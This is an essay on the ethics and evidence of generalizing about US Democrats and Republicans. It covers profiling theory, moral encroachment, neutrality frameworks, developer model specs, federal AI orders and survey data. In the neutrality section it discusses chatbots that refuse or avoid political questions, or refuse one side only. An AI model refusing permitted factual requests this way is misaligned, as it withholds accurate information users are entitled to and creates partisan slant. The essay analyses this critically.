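The condition about merit excludes many harmless inferences. Guessing that a woman is shorter than the man she is with relies on her sex but does not judge her, whereas suspecting someone of a crime does judge them. The conditions about responsibility explain why it is worse to suspect a passenger because of their race than because they bought a plane ticket with cash, which is something they did.

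An adult who joined the Republican Party is responsible for being a Republican, so Mogensen's principle does not apply. Inferring that this person wants a smaller government is also not usually a judgment about merit. But the principle would come closer to applying if an employer concluded from group averages that a Democratic applicant was disloyal. People deserve praise or blame for how loyal they are, and many adopt their parents' politics much as they adopt their parents' religion. People disagree about how responsible someone is for a party affiliation acquired this way.

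The ability to leave a group may also matter less than it seems. Hosein (2018) argues that profiling African Americans and Muslims is impermissible but that profiling white men may be permissible, depending on history and social context. People can convert to Islam or give it up, whereas white men did not choose to be white men, so on Hosein's view choice cannot determine whether profiling is permissible. Leaving a group can also require a sacrifice. A Democrat who is tired of other people's assumptions can change registration, but that means giving up a form of political expression, and nobody should have to do that to get a fair hearing.

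On historical grounds, American partisans have a much weaker complaint than black Americans. Democrats and Republicans have each governed the country many times, and neither group has faced anything like slavery or segregation because of its party. Smaller parties have been treated worse. In 1949 a federal jury convicted eleven leaders of the Communist Party under a law against advocating the overthrow of the government. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, the army and allied militias killed at least half a million people, many of them for real or suspected links to the Communist Party. An accurate figure for the share of Communists in a particular farmers' union would have been dangerous to publish there, even if the members had joined freely.

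Party and race also overlap. Black Americans have voted overwhelmingly for Democratic presidential candidates since the 1960s, so guessing that a black voter is a Democrat is racial profiling as well as political profiling. Listeners can also hear some remarks about Democrats, such as ones about welfare, as remarks about race. The complaint in these cases is stronger than the one partisans generally have.

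### Whether high stakes raise the evidence a belief needs

Some philosophers think that a belief can wrong a person even if the believer never acts on it. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu considers someone who infers from a diner's race that the diner will tip badly. Basu argues that the belief wrongs the diner even if it fits the statistics and turns out to be true.

One explanation is moral encroachment, the idea that moral considerations affect how much evidence a belief needs before it is justified or counts as knowledge. Sarah Moss, in *Moral Encroachment* (2018), suggests that people forming opinions about someone often have a moral duty to keep in mind that this person may be an exception to the statistics. While that possibility remains open, they do not know that the generalization applies to that person. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger separates confidence in a claim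 from acceptance, which means relying on the claim as if it were settled. On her view, someone may be 75% confident on the basis of statistics, but acceptance needs stronger evidence when mistakes would wrong people.

Critics answer that this confuses the justification of a belief with its costs. A bribe can make it worthwhile to believe something without making it any more likely to be true, and the harm that a belief would do seems similar. On this view, ordinary decision-making already takes care of the stakes. A person should act on a prediction when:

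(chance of being right) × (benefit if right) > (chance of being wrong) × (cost if wrong)

Suppose a canvasser is 75% confident that a Republican will refuse to sign a petition for a larger library budget. If wrongly skipping a house does as much harm as rightly skipping one does good, the canvasser should skip any house where the chance of refusal is above 50%, including this one. Suppose also that the library's manager is 75% confident that a Republican employee would neglect a new spending programme, and is considering removing the employee from it. If a wrong removal does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the manager should not remove the employee without being more than 90% confident. The two predictions are equally well supported and only the decisions differ, so the critics see no need for a special rule about belief.

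James Fritz, in *Moral Encroachment and Reasons of the Wrong Kind* (2020), thinks the criticism succeeds against radical versions of moral encroachment but fails against moderate ones. Moderate versions appeal to what might go wrong if the belief were false, which has an obvious connection with how sure one needs to be. Radical versions hold that a belief can be bad in itself, whether true or false, and Fritz argues that their defenders cannot connect this badness to the chance of error in the right way. Cases like that of Basu's diner, who really is a bad tipper, need a radical version.

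Most political guesses have low stakes, so moderate moral encroachment would rarely forbid them. A neighbour who never hears about the petition loses very little. In decisions about jobs, custody or police files, even an accurate figure of 75% is poor support for treating a person's opinion as settled. High stakes can also count in favour of relying on a generalization. An asylum officer who demanded near-certainty before accepting that supporters of a banned party face danger would put an applicant's life at risk.

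### The cost of ignoring base rates

Refusing to use group statistics also has drawbacks. Tamar Gendler's *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) describes a dilemma for people who reject racism but live in a society shaped by it. Either they fail to take in facts about which groups hold which social positions, and are less accurate, or they take in those facts and then have to control the associations that come with them. In one of her examples, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club when a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the black men in the building probably did work there, so her guess drew on a real pattern, but it also insulted him.

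The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* illustrates the loss of accuracy. An ethics teacher asked students whether Steve, a man whose personality sounded like a librarian's, was more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. The United States has about two million farmers, 70% of them men, and fewer than 150,000 librarians, about 20% of them men. That makes at least 45 male farmers for every male librarian. Even if the description is twenty times as likely to fit a librarian as a farmer, Steve is more than twice as likely to be a farmer. One student objected that the calculation was morally suspect because it generalized about gender.

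A similar calculation for parties shows that base rates can correct a stereotype as well as supply one. In a county of 800 Republicans and 200 Democrats, about 192 Republicans and 158 Democrats would want a bigger government if Pew's national figures (24% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats) held there. A partisan in that county who wants a bigger government therefore has about a 55% chance of being a Republican. An observer who relied only on each party's image would guess "Democrat" and be wrong more often than right.

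Gendler's dilemma is less severe for party than for race. People can remember that most Democrats want more government services without storing a demeaning association, because Democrats campaign on that position. The dilemma returns for traits that partisans would not claim for themselves, such as aggression or dishonesty. People may also misremember an accurate figure. The stereotype theory of Bordalo and colleagues implies that someone who learns that a quarter of Republicans want a bigger government may soon remember the share as close to zero.

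### Accurate figures that mislead

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Jessie Munton argues that a belief in an accurate statistic can still be flawed. When people learn a statistic, they also form an idea of where else it would hold, often without noticing. Munton calls this the statistic's projectability. Someone who correctly believes that one group at a school gets lower maths scores than another may also assume that the gap would persist with different teaching or at a different school. If the gap would not persist, the person has made a mistake even though the figure is right. The same mistake can occur with statistics about weather or machinery, so it does not depend on the moral stakes.

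In *Racial Profiling and the Political Philosophy of Race*, Lever describes how a similar mistake might arise. She imagines that white people are much more likely than others to drive drunk, and that police include race in their profile of drunk drivers. The profile contains no information about causes. But because white people live in varied circumstances, an onlooker may assume the cause is something they all share and conclude that it is whiteness itself. Lever thinks this temptation grows with the size of the group. Her remedy is to remember that most members of the group don't behave this way.

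Both arguments apply to parties almost unchanged, since they concern what people conclude from a number, and each large American party has tens of millions of supporters. Party statistics may be even less projectable than racial ones. Supporters of the president's party usually rate the economy more highly than opponents do, and the pattern tends to reverse when the other party wins the White House. "Republicans are gloomier than Democrats about the economy" can therefore be accurate one year and false the next, and even when accurate it isn't evidence of a gloomy temperament. Even a stable figure may depend on the country. A reader can't learn from an American survey how supporters of a conservative party in Germany feel about public services.

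The objection is also easier to answer than the others, because a speaker can supply the missing information. "In April 2025, 24% of US Republicans told Pew that they preferred a bigger government with more services" gives the date, the country and the question. It leaves out the cause, which is better than implying a false one, though a careful speaker might add that the survey did not measure the cause.

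### Insulting a group by describing it

Most of these arguments concern individuals harmed by an inference about them, but a description can also insult a group without anyone drawing an inference about a particular member. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, whose argument Mogensen summarises, holds that racial profiling conveys a demeaning message. She argues that, given the history of race in the United States, a policy that relies on a crime statistic also expresses something like "blacks are naturally disposed to be criminals". Mogensen objects that secret profiling conveys no message to anyone, yet most opponents of profiling would still condemn it. The objection weakens Hellman's account of police stops, but it hardly applies to public statements, which always have an audience.

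Whether an accurate generalization insults a group depends on the trait and on what the audience already associates with the group. "Republicans are less likely than Democrats to want a bigger government" describes a position that most Republicans would defend, so few could reasonably take offence. "Republicans care less about poor people" would offend many of them, even if a speaker could cite a questionnaire to support it, because it presents a disagreement about policy as a defect of character. An accurate remark doesn't misrepresent Republicans, but it can still demean them, for example when it is unflattering and nobody asked for it.

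American partisans do not have the history Hellman relies on, and it would be an exaggeration to say that an unflattering average keeps either group in an inferior position. They do face hostility, some of it from people who enjoy seeing opponents humiliated, and such people can use a neutral statistic to attack them. This is a reason to word the statistic carefully, but withholding it would leave exaggerated beliefs uncorrected.

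### When a model only reports a figure

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what share of Republicans want a bigger government, and it answers 24%, with the date, country and survey question. No particular Republican has lost anything. Eidelson's requirement concerns how one person treats another, and Mogensen's principle requires that someone be treated worse, so neither applies to the answer. Moral encroachment also gives little reason to object, because a good survey is strong evidence about the group and the answer makes no claim about any one member. Munton's objection does apply, but the answer's wording addresses it. The answer could also insult someone, though the subject makes that unlikely.

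Many answers together are harder to judge than one. Mogensen argues that racial profiling is a serious wrong partly because each stop belongs to a pattern of similar acts that together do great damage. He cites the philosopher Marilyn Frye, who compares oppression to a birdcage, in which no single wire would hold the bird. A chatbot that volunteered unflattering averages about Democrats in thousands of conversations could do harm that no single answer would reveal, though in a country where Democrats regularly win elections, that harm would fall far short of oppression. Risse and Zeckhauser think minorities have a legitimate complaint when police profile only them, even if each stop would have been acceptable by itself. Republicans could likewise complain about a chatbot that supplied unflattering averages about them but refused to do so for Democrats.

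The effect of an answer can also depend on why someone asks the question. *Statistical Discrimination* (Lever, 2016) reports Lippert-Rasmussen's view that when statistical discrimination is wrong, the wrong lies in some other feature of the treatment or the reasons for it, not in the use of statistics. A chatbot would give the same accurate 24% figure to a student writing an essay and to a manager sorting job applicants. If the manager explains the plan, the chatbot's answer becomes a step in profiling, and each applicant can object to it as an individual.

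## What political neutrality asks of a speaker

Political neutrality concerns fairness between sides, which is separate from fairness to individuals. A job applicant who loses out because a manager relied on a chatbot's figure about Republicans can complain of being treated unfairly as an individual. A manager who stereotyped Democrats and Republicans equally would be neutral between the parties but unfair to many applicants. A chatbot could also be fair to every individual and still favour one party, for instance by explaining that party's views more sympathetically.

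When people accuse a speaker of taking sides, they can mean that the speaker wanted to help one side, that the speaker used a double standard, or only that one side came out looking worse. Political philosophers have separated these complaints, mostly while arguing about how a state should treat citizens with different religions and ways of life.

### Aim, treatment and outcome

A speaker who does not intend to favour either side has neutrality of aim. In *Political Liberalism*, John Rawls described a state with this kind of neutrality as one that does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", meaning a religion or general philosophy of life (quoted in Fisher, Appel and colleagues, *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, 2025). Rawls thought a just state could have neutral aims but not neutral effects, because any set of institutions helps some ways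 of life win followers. Compulsory schooling, for example, makes life harder for a sect that depends on its children never meeting outsiders.

Neutrality of outcome means producing results that favour or flatter neither side. Joseph Raz came closer to this idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he described a neutral party as one who helps or hinders the others equally. A speaker can be more or less neutral in this sense. Raz was explaining the idea more than recommending it, since he did not think governments should be neutral about which ways of life are good.

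Neutrality of treatment means applying the same standards and effort to each side. The philosopher Alan Patten defended a version of it in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). On his account, a state can accommodate two ways of life equally even if one later loses most of its followers.

The three kinds of neutrality often go together, but when the facts favour one side, a speaker may achieve some without the others. Suppose a newspaper corrects every false statement that two candidates make in a debate, and one candidate makes 12 while the other makes four. The newspaper has applied the same rule to both, and its editor may not have wanted to help either, but the outcome is lopsided. To print equal numbers of corrections, the editor would have to overlook some of the first candidate's errors or invent some for the second, and either would be a double standard.

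The outcome of a group generalization is harder to judge, because which party it helps depends on who is listening. "Democrats favour more government spending on services than Republicans do" may please a voter who wants better schools and put off one who wants lower taxes. "Republicans score higher on questionnaires about group loyalty" sounds like praise to someone who admires loyalty and like an accusation of tribalism to someone who doesn't.

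Aims are also hard to check. Fisher and colleagues point out that observers can't fully discern a decision-maker's intent, and that the consequences of a decision are uncertain. It is unclear whether a language model has political aims, so people usually ask about its developer's aims instead. Treatment is the easiest of the three to test, since anyone can send a chatbot matching requests about each party and compare the answers.

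### One rule, unequal sanctions

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues documented a real case in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Nature, 2024). American conservatives had long complained that social media companies suspended them for their politics. In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, the researchers selected 9,000 politically active Twitter users, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group, about 4.4 times the 4.5% suspended in the Biden group.

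Twitter suspended more users from the Trump group, but that group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. A rule against sharing such links would have led to more suspensions of conservatives even if nobody at Twitter had looked at a user's politics. The difference would still look like bias if judged by outcome alone.

Such a study needs a way to decide which sites are low-quality. Many conservatives distrust professional fact-checkers, so a study that relied on them alone would have persuaded few of the people complaining. The researchers also used ratings from ordinary Americans, both in groups balanced between the parties and in groups of only Republicans. The Trump group shared more low-quality news by every measure. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 2016 to 2023 and people in 16 countries.

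This doesn't rule out bias by Twitter. The researchers couldn't see why the company had suspended each account, and the Trump group's accounts were also more likely to be bots, which is another possible reason for suspension. They conclude only that unequal suspensions don't prove bias, because a politically neutral rule should produce them too.

The Republican ratings rebut the charge that liberals defined quality, but a platform still needs a reason to punish low-quality links in particular. If it had punished some other kind of bad behaviour, the imbalance might have been smaller or reversed. Enforcing a rule evenly therefore shows that a platform treats people neutrally under that rule, but critics can still question the rule's aim.

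Similarly, a developer who trains a chatbot to rely on well-rated news sources will probably give it fewer of the sources that conservatives share. Fisher and colleagues cite the Mosleh study when they note that the quality of information may differ by political viewpoint, so equal representation could require a model to include worse information. The Mosleh finding is also a generalization about groups. It supports a comparison between politically active social media users, but "Republicans spread fake news" would turn that comparison into a claim about tens of millions of people, many of whom share no news at all.

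### Whether full neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can be completely neutral about politics. A commitment to neutrality itself favours some values, such as tolerance and civility, over others. A position halfway between left and right isn't neutral either, because moderates have political positions too. Silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Language models also face technical obstacles, because people's slants enter the training data and the ratings developers use. Models choose words partly at random, so one that was neutral on average could still give a slanted answer.

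These arguments work better against neutrality of outcome than against the more modest demand that a speaker hold both parties to the same standard. A speaker can take a centrist position on how much the government should spend, but not on what percentage of Democrats told Pew that they wanted a bigger government. Fisher and colleagues also accept that some narrower forms of neutrality may be possible for people who share the values behind them.

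They propose that developers approximate neutrality, and they describe eight ways to do so. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to the sentence "Democrats favour more government spending on services than Republicans do".

| Technique | What happens | Does it allow the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | No |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | No, though it might describe the federal budget |
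| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Yes, probably with each side's reasons |
| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | Yes, though a label would wrongly suggest that the finding was slanted |
| Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever asks, and treats similar topics alike | Yes, if it also states comparable findings about Republicans |
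| Reflective neutrality | The model matches the user's own leaning | Yes, for users who would like it |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | Yes |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different leanings compete | Yes, even from a model that only ever discusses Democrats |

Only refusal and avoidance clearly rule out the sentence, and both can create a slant. Fisher and colleagues warn that a model that refuses political requests from only one side becomes biased as a system. They also note that when a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, a model that avoids the question by stating the current share may seem to endorse it.

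Reflective neutrality is too permissive. Users would hear accurate but unflattering findings about the other party's supporters, and might become more prejudiced without hearing anything false. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that personalised systems may reinforce users' biases in this way.

Uniform neutrality comes closest to ordinary ideas of fairness. Fisher and colleagues write it as:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

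Here M is the model's output, x is the request, and K and L are two sets of background information about the user, such as living in a liberal or a conservative state. The condition compares answers only with each other, so a chatbot that told everyone that 95% of Democrats want a bigger government would satisfy it, although Pew's figure is 79%. None of the eight formal definitions includes accuracy, so a developer who wants a model to be truthful as well as neutral has to require truthfulness separately.

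In their own test, however, Fisher and colleagues wanted models to answer some questions directly. They asked several models 44 questions about voting, taken from official US websites, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave plain factual answers 88.6% of the time. They also wanted direct answers about universal human rights, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints in 68.8% of its responses. Much newer models have since replaced both. People who checked a sample of the answers agreed with how they had been classified 75% of the time.

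A question about which party's voters want more public services seems to belong with the voting questions, because researchers can answer it with a good survey. The loyalty finding is harder because researchers agree fairly well on who scores higher but disagree about what the questionnaire measures. A good answer would give the scores directly and present more than one view of what they mean.

### False balance and professional reticence

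Journalists have argued for decades about when to give two sides equal room. Critics call it false balance when coverage presents two sides as equally supported but the evidence favors one. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles on global warming published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Climate scientists broadly agreed by then that humans were contributing, so the equal treatment gave readers a wrong idea of the evidence.

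The BBC, which has a duty of impartiality, reached the same conclusion in 2018. Its guidance told journalists that they did not need to include outright deniers of climate change, just as they would not invite someone to deny last Saturday's football result.

A chatbot can sound fair while misleading people about partisans. Suppose someone asks it which party's voters are more likely to prefer a bigger government, and it replies that people in both parties hold a range of views. The reply is true, but it leaves out the gap of 55 percentage points between the parties. The chatbot would make a similar mistake if it matched every well-supported finding about Democrats with a poorly supported one about Republicans, just to have the same number for each party.

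Defenders of balance can answer that whoever decides which questions are settled may have political views too. If nearly everyone in a newsroom votes the same way, they may be quick to treat the other side's claims as refuted. Giving opponents space protects readers against that error. This is a good reason to check carefully whether a question is settled, but it doesn't justify treating a difference between groups as an open question when surveys have repeatedly found it to be large.

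*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong about the first version of OpenAI's rules for its models, suggests a way to reduce the problem. It calls the "both sides" approach crude and recommends that a model separate empirical claims from value judgments. This is straightforward for spending. How many Democrats want more public services is an empirical question, while whether they are right to want them depends partly on values. "Republicans put loyalty before principle" mixes the two, so a model following the essay's advice would report the questionnaire scores and leave out the judgment.

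Doctors and librarians generally keep their political opinions to themselves at work, partly because people who need their help should not have to hear those opinions first. Clients may also give a professional's politics more weight than they deserve. The University of Chicago's Kalven Committee applied similar reasoning to universities in 1967, arguing that a university should be a home for critics and should usually not take political positions of its own. The case for reticence is stronger for a chatbot, because a small influence on each of its users could affect an election.

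A speaker who keeps political opinions private can still report survey results, which aren't opinions. A librarian who refused to tell a student what Pew had found would be unhelpful. But if the librarian answered and then volunteered a series of unflattering findings about Republicans, the student could easily guess the librarian's opinion, even though the librarian hadn't stated one.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

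Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the behaviour it wants from them. The constitution asks Claude to be even-handed about politics by default and generally not to volunteer political opinions, and compares this with how most professionals behave towards the public. It also asks Claude to be accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics, to use neutral terms instead of loaded ones where possible, and to try to represent several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

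Claude needs to present several perspectives only where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, which limits false balance. There is an empirical consensus that Democrats favour more spending on services, so Claude can state this without looking for someone who denies it. If the user asks whether more spending would be good, several perspectives become appropriate because there is no moral consensus. "Democrats are big spenders" fails the separate requirement to use neutral terms.

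The constitution contains no explicit rule that truth outranks balance, but other passages suggest it. Askell and colleagues list balanced perspectives on controversial topics among the defaults that operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn off, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. Factual accuracy is not on that list, although the list is only illustrative. The section on honesty also tells Claude not to create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. This applies to a chatbot that tells the truth about both parties but picks only unflattering truths about one.

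In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues say they want people across the political spectrum to "rightly" see Claude as fair. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, instead defines neutrality by the approval of people on each side, although he agrees that true facts alone can deceive. If partisans disliked an accurate figure, a rule based only on approval could count against stating it, but under the constitution, Claude should still be accurate.

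In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic also published some of the character traits it has used in training since early 2024. One is that Claude should try to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This is harder to reconcile with accuracy, because listeners may guess a speaker's politics from facts as well as opinions. Someone who hears that conservatives share more low-quality news may assume that the speaker is a liberal. If Claude avoided every fact that might prompt such a guess, it would be less accurate about whichever side the facts favoured less. But the trait describes what Claude should try to do, and another trait is to present objective data, so the traits can reasonably be read to mean that Claude should state such facts without showing approval or disapproval.

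Under another trait, Claude should not produce material for political advertising or for "targeting strategies based on political ideology". If a campaign manager asked for messages that used the loyalty finding to pressure Republicans to stay with the party, Claude would have a reason to decline, even if the finding is accurate.

Neither document has a specific rule for describing party supporters. Askell and colleagues also don't explain how many findings about each party would make a fair selection. They concede their approach to ethics is not fully neutral between philosophical positions, and hope to make value judgments that a wide range of people can accept. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

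### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a rulebook called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the current version, dated 29 October 2026, as a reorganisation around underlying values. These include honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of.

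On politics, the main rule is that the model should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. It also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, adds that users and developers may explicitly request a viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing their preferences. This rules out most of what Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality. A model that suspects a user is a Democrat shouldn't select facts about Republicans to please that user, but it can make the case against Republicans if a user openly asks for it.

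An earlier version of OpenAI's rulebook had a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes its core idea as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". Under that wording, a viewpoint should be included if it is significant and has reliable support, so the evidence limits which views need to be balanced. Someone still has to decide which sources are reliable, a question Mosleh and colleagues also faced.

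The earlier wording is probably still a good guide to OpenAI's thinking, since Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version is similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is a true but unflattering average about one party. A model should state it to be honest, but a default of objectivity doesn't determine what else the model should say alongside it.

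Loaded questions are a little easier to handle. "Why do Republicans put loyalty before principle?" assumes something that no questionnaire has shown. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises in an August 2026 revision. A model that answered the question as asked would make the user's assumption look like a finding. It would be more accurate and less partisan to explain first what the questionnaires measure.

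Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. The documents are therefore evidence of what the developers intend, which bears on neutrality of aim, but tests are needed to find out how the models treat each side.

### US federal rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, so companies can still sell other models to the public. The order may affect those models too, because the federal government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, as Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* notes.

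The order sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

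The order has no rule for which principle should give way when they conflict. How often they conflict depends on how an official defines neutrality. An official who judged intent would have no objection to a model that accurately reports the parties' views on spending, since it has neither manipulated anyone nor intentionally made a partisan judgment. An official who judged outcomes might instead count how often a model's statements reflected badly on each party, and a truthful model could fail that test.

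It also names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour, but no equivalent from the right. A critic can fairly object that this is not neutral treatment, even though the general principle covers dogmas of every kind. The example illustrates Fisher and colleagues' claim that people can hardly define neutrality without taking some position.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must ask sellers for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of how the model works, and users must have a way to report outputs that break the principles. These requirements mostly amount to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency. The guidance doesn't set a passing score for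 neutrality, rank neutrality against truth, or specifically address statements about Democrats or Republicans as groups.

A second executive order that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to putting truth first. It targets state laws that the administration considers burdensome, including any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". Trump directed the Commerce Department to identify such laws and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when they conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. He also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which it did in January 2026. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the task force still has to persuade judges.

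The order's main example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. It warns that the law might force models to give false results to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently. This is again the conflict between accurate treatment and equal outcomes, and the order favors accuracy. But the Colorado law, as passed in 2024, covered important decisions in areas such as employment and housing, and its protected characteristics included race and sex but not political party. It therefore did not apply to a chatbot that told a student what share of Republicans want a bigger government.

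The phrase "truthful outputs" is also unclear. A percentage from a good survey is truthful in the ordinary sense, but the order doesn't define the phrase precisely enough to settle whether it covers a prediction about one person based on that percentage.

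## What surveys and spending records show about partisans

A rule that puts truth before balance helps only when there is evidence about what is true. Researchers have good evidence about what Democrats and Republicans think of public services, but weaker evidence about how they use their own money. It is even harder to tell which party's supporters are more loyal, because votes, questionnaires and shopping records measure different things and give conflicting results. Nearly all of this research concerns the United States, so it may not apply to partisans elsewhere.

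### Opinions on public services

The best-supported claim is that Democrats favour more government spending on services than Republicans do. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,589 adults in April 2025 and found a 55-point gap between the parties over bigger government. The parties also disagreed about particular services. Nine in ten Democrats thought the federal government was responsible for providing health insurance for all Americans, compared with 45% of Republicans. For a college education the figures were 58% and 22%, and for high-speed internet 60% and 31%.

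The partisan gap over the size of government has widened. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Democrats who preferred a bigger government rose from 59% in 2015 to 74% in 2024, while the share of Republicans who did fell from roughly a third in 2004 to 20% in 2024. A chatbot that relied on ten-year-old articles would be right about which party is more likely to prefer a bigger government but would probably understate the gap.

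The claim that Democrats want more government spending on services than Republicans do is weaker without the words "on services". Sanders (2025), in *Where U.S. adults think the government is spending too much*, reported on a January 2025 poll of 1,147 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten Republicans thought the government was spending too little on border security, and most thought it was spending too little on the military. Slightly less than half of Democrats thought the military was getting too much. A writer who looked only at those two budgets could accurately say that Republicans want more spending than Democrats. But about two-thirds of Republicans and a strong majority of Democrats wanted more spending on Social Security, the public pension scheme.

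Questions about the whole budget are less useful. In 2023, six in ten Americans told AP-NORC that the government spent too much overall, but most Americans also think it spends too little on several of its largest programmes. This may be partly because people misjudge where the money goes. Sanders cites surveys in which Americans guessed, on average, that foreign aid takes up 31% of the federal budget, when it actually takes up about 1% or less. Someone who wants "less spending" because of that mistake may not want cuts to any large programme.

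### How the party in power changes the answers

Concern about government debt used to be an easy example of a Republican trait. *Share of Democrats saying federal budget deficit is a top problem spikes*, a set of Pew figures, gives the percentage of each party's supporters who called the deficit a very big problem:

| Survey date | President | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Trump | 56% | 53% |
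| June 2020 | Trump | 49% | 45% |
| April 2021 | Biden | 71% | 31% |
| May 2024 | Biden | 71% | 35% |
| February 2025 | Trump | 66% | 47% |
| April 2026 | Trump | 62% | 66% |

The claim that Republicans are twice as likely as Democrats to see the deficit as a very big problem was accurate in May 2024 but false by April 2026. The Democrats' four-point lead in the April survey is close to the margin of error, so it is safer to write that the gap has closed than that it has reversed. A March 2026 Gallup poll cited by Fortune (2026) also found almost no difference, with 47% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats calling federal spending and the deficit a major concern.

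The partisan gap on inflation reversed. In *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*, Gracia and Shepard (2026) report that 80% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats saw inflation as a very big problem in May 2024. Two years later the figures were 55% and 74%. But Democrats were more worried than Republicans about the cost of health care in all ten of Pew's surveys from 2018 to 2026, whoever was president. A series of surveys taken under presidents of both parties can therefore show whether a difference between the parties is lasting, which a single survey can't.

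Partisans' answers about government spending can shift when a new president changes policy, though some partisans probably do change their answers simply to suit their side. Under Trump, the share of Republicans who thought the government spent too little on border security fell from about eight in ten in January 2025 to about half in June, according to AP-NORC's *Few want spending reductions on federal benefit programs* (2025). Over the same months, the share of Democrats who thought it spent too much rose from about three in ten to about half. "Too little" means too little compared with what people think the government is doing now, so a Republican who wanted a stricter border, and thought Trump was providing one, could stop answering "too little" while still wanting the same policy.

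The share of Republicans who thought the government was responsible for ensuring an adequate standard of living rose by 20 percentage points between April 2021 and April 2025. The president's party changed between those surveys, but prices also rose sharply, so the two surveys alone can't separate their effects.

### Household spending after elections

If partisans believe what they say when they rate the economy more highly under their own president, they should buy more after their side wins an election. In 2009 the political scientists Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber tested this with data on taxable sales in US counties, and reported that changes in spending after elections depended on local partisanship.

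The finding has not held up well. McGrath (2017), in *Economic Behavior and the Partisan Perceptual Screen*, reanalysed the data and found that the relationship disappeared when she left out one state in one year, Texas in 1996. She also collected data on the next two presidential elections and found no effect in either. She concluded that partisans probably don't perceive the economy differently, and that many of their survey answers may be a way of supporting their party.

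Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2023), in *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*, also found large shifts in stated optimism after the 2008 and 2016 elections but no effect on actual spending. A summary by Chicago Booth, Sufi's business school, gives details from their working papers. The jump in optimism after Trump's win in 2016 was eight or nine times as large as the one after George W. Bush's in 2000. Republicans told Gallup that their spending had gone up by 6%, but by June 2017 car buying had not increased in counties that had voted heavily for Trump.

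*Government Economic Policy, Sentiments, and Consumption*, an earlier paper by the same three economists, estimated the effect precisely enough to rule out a large one. This makes it less likely that the later study found no effect because its data were too poor to detect one.

Wang, Koh and Monninger (2026), in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, suggest why partisans' optimism about the economy has little effect on their spending. People seem to judge the national economy according to their party but decide what to buy based on their own circumstances. The study covers expectations around 12 presidential elections, starting with 1980. After the 2024 election, Republicans' estimate of the chance of higher national unemployment fell by 11.2 percentage points. Democrats' estimate had fallen by 7.7 points after the 2020 election. But partisans' estimates of the chance of losing their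 own job barely moved. In a standard model of household spending, the beliefs about national unemployment predicted much larger changes in spending than the survey data showed, while the beliefs about people's own jobs predicted changes of about the right size.

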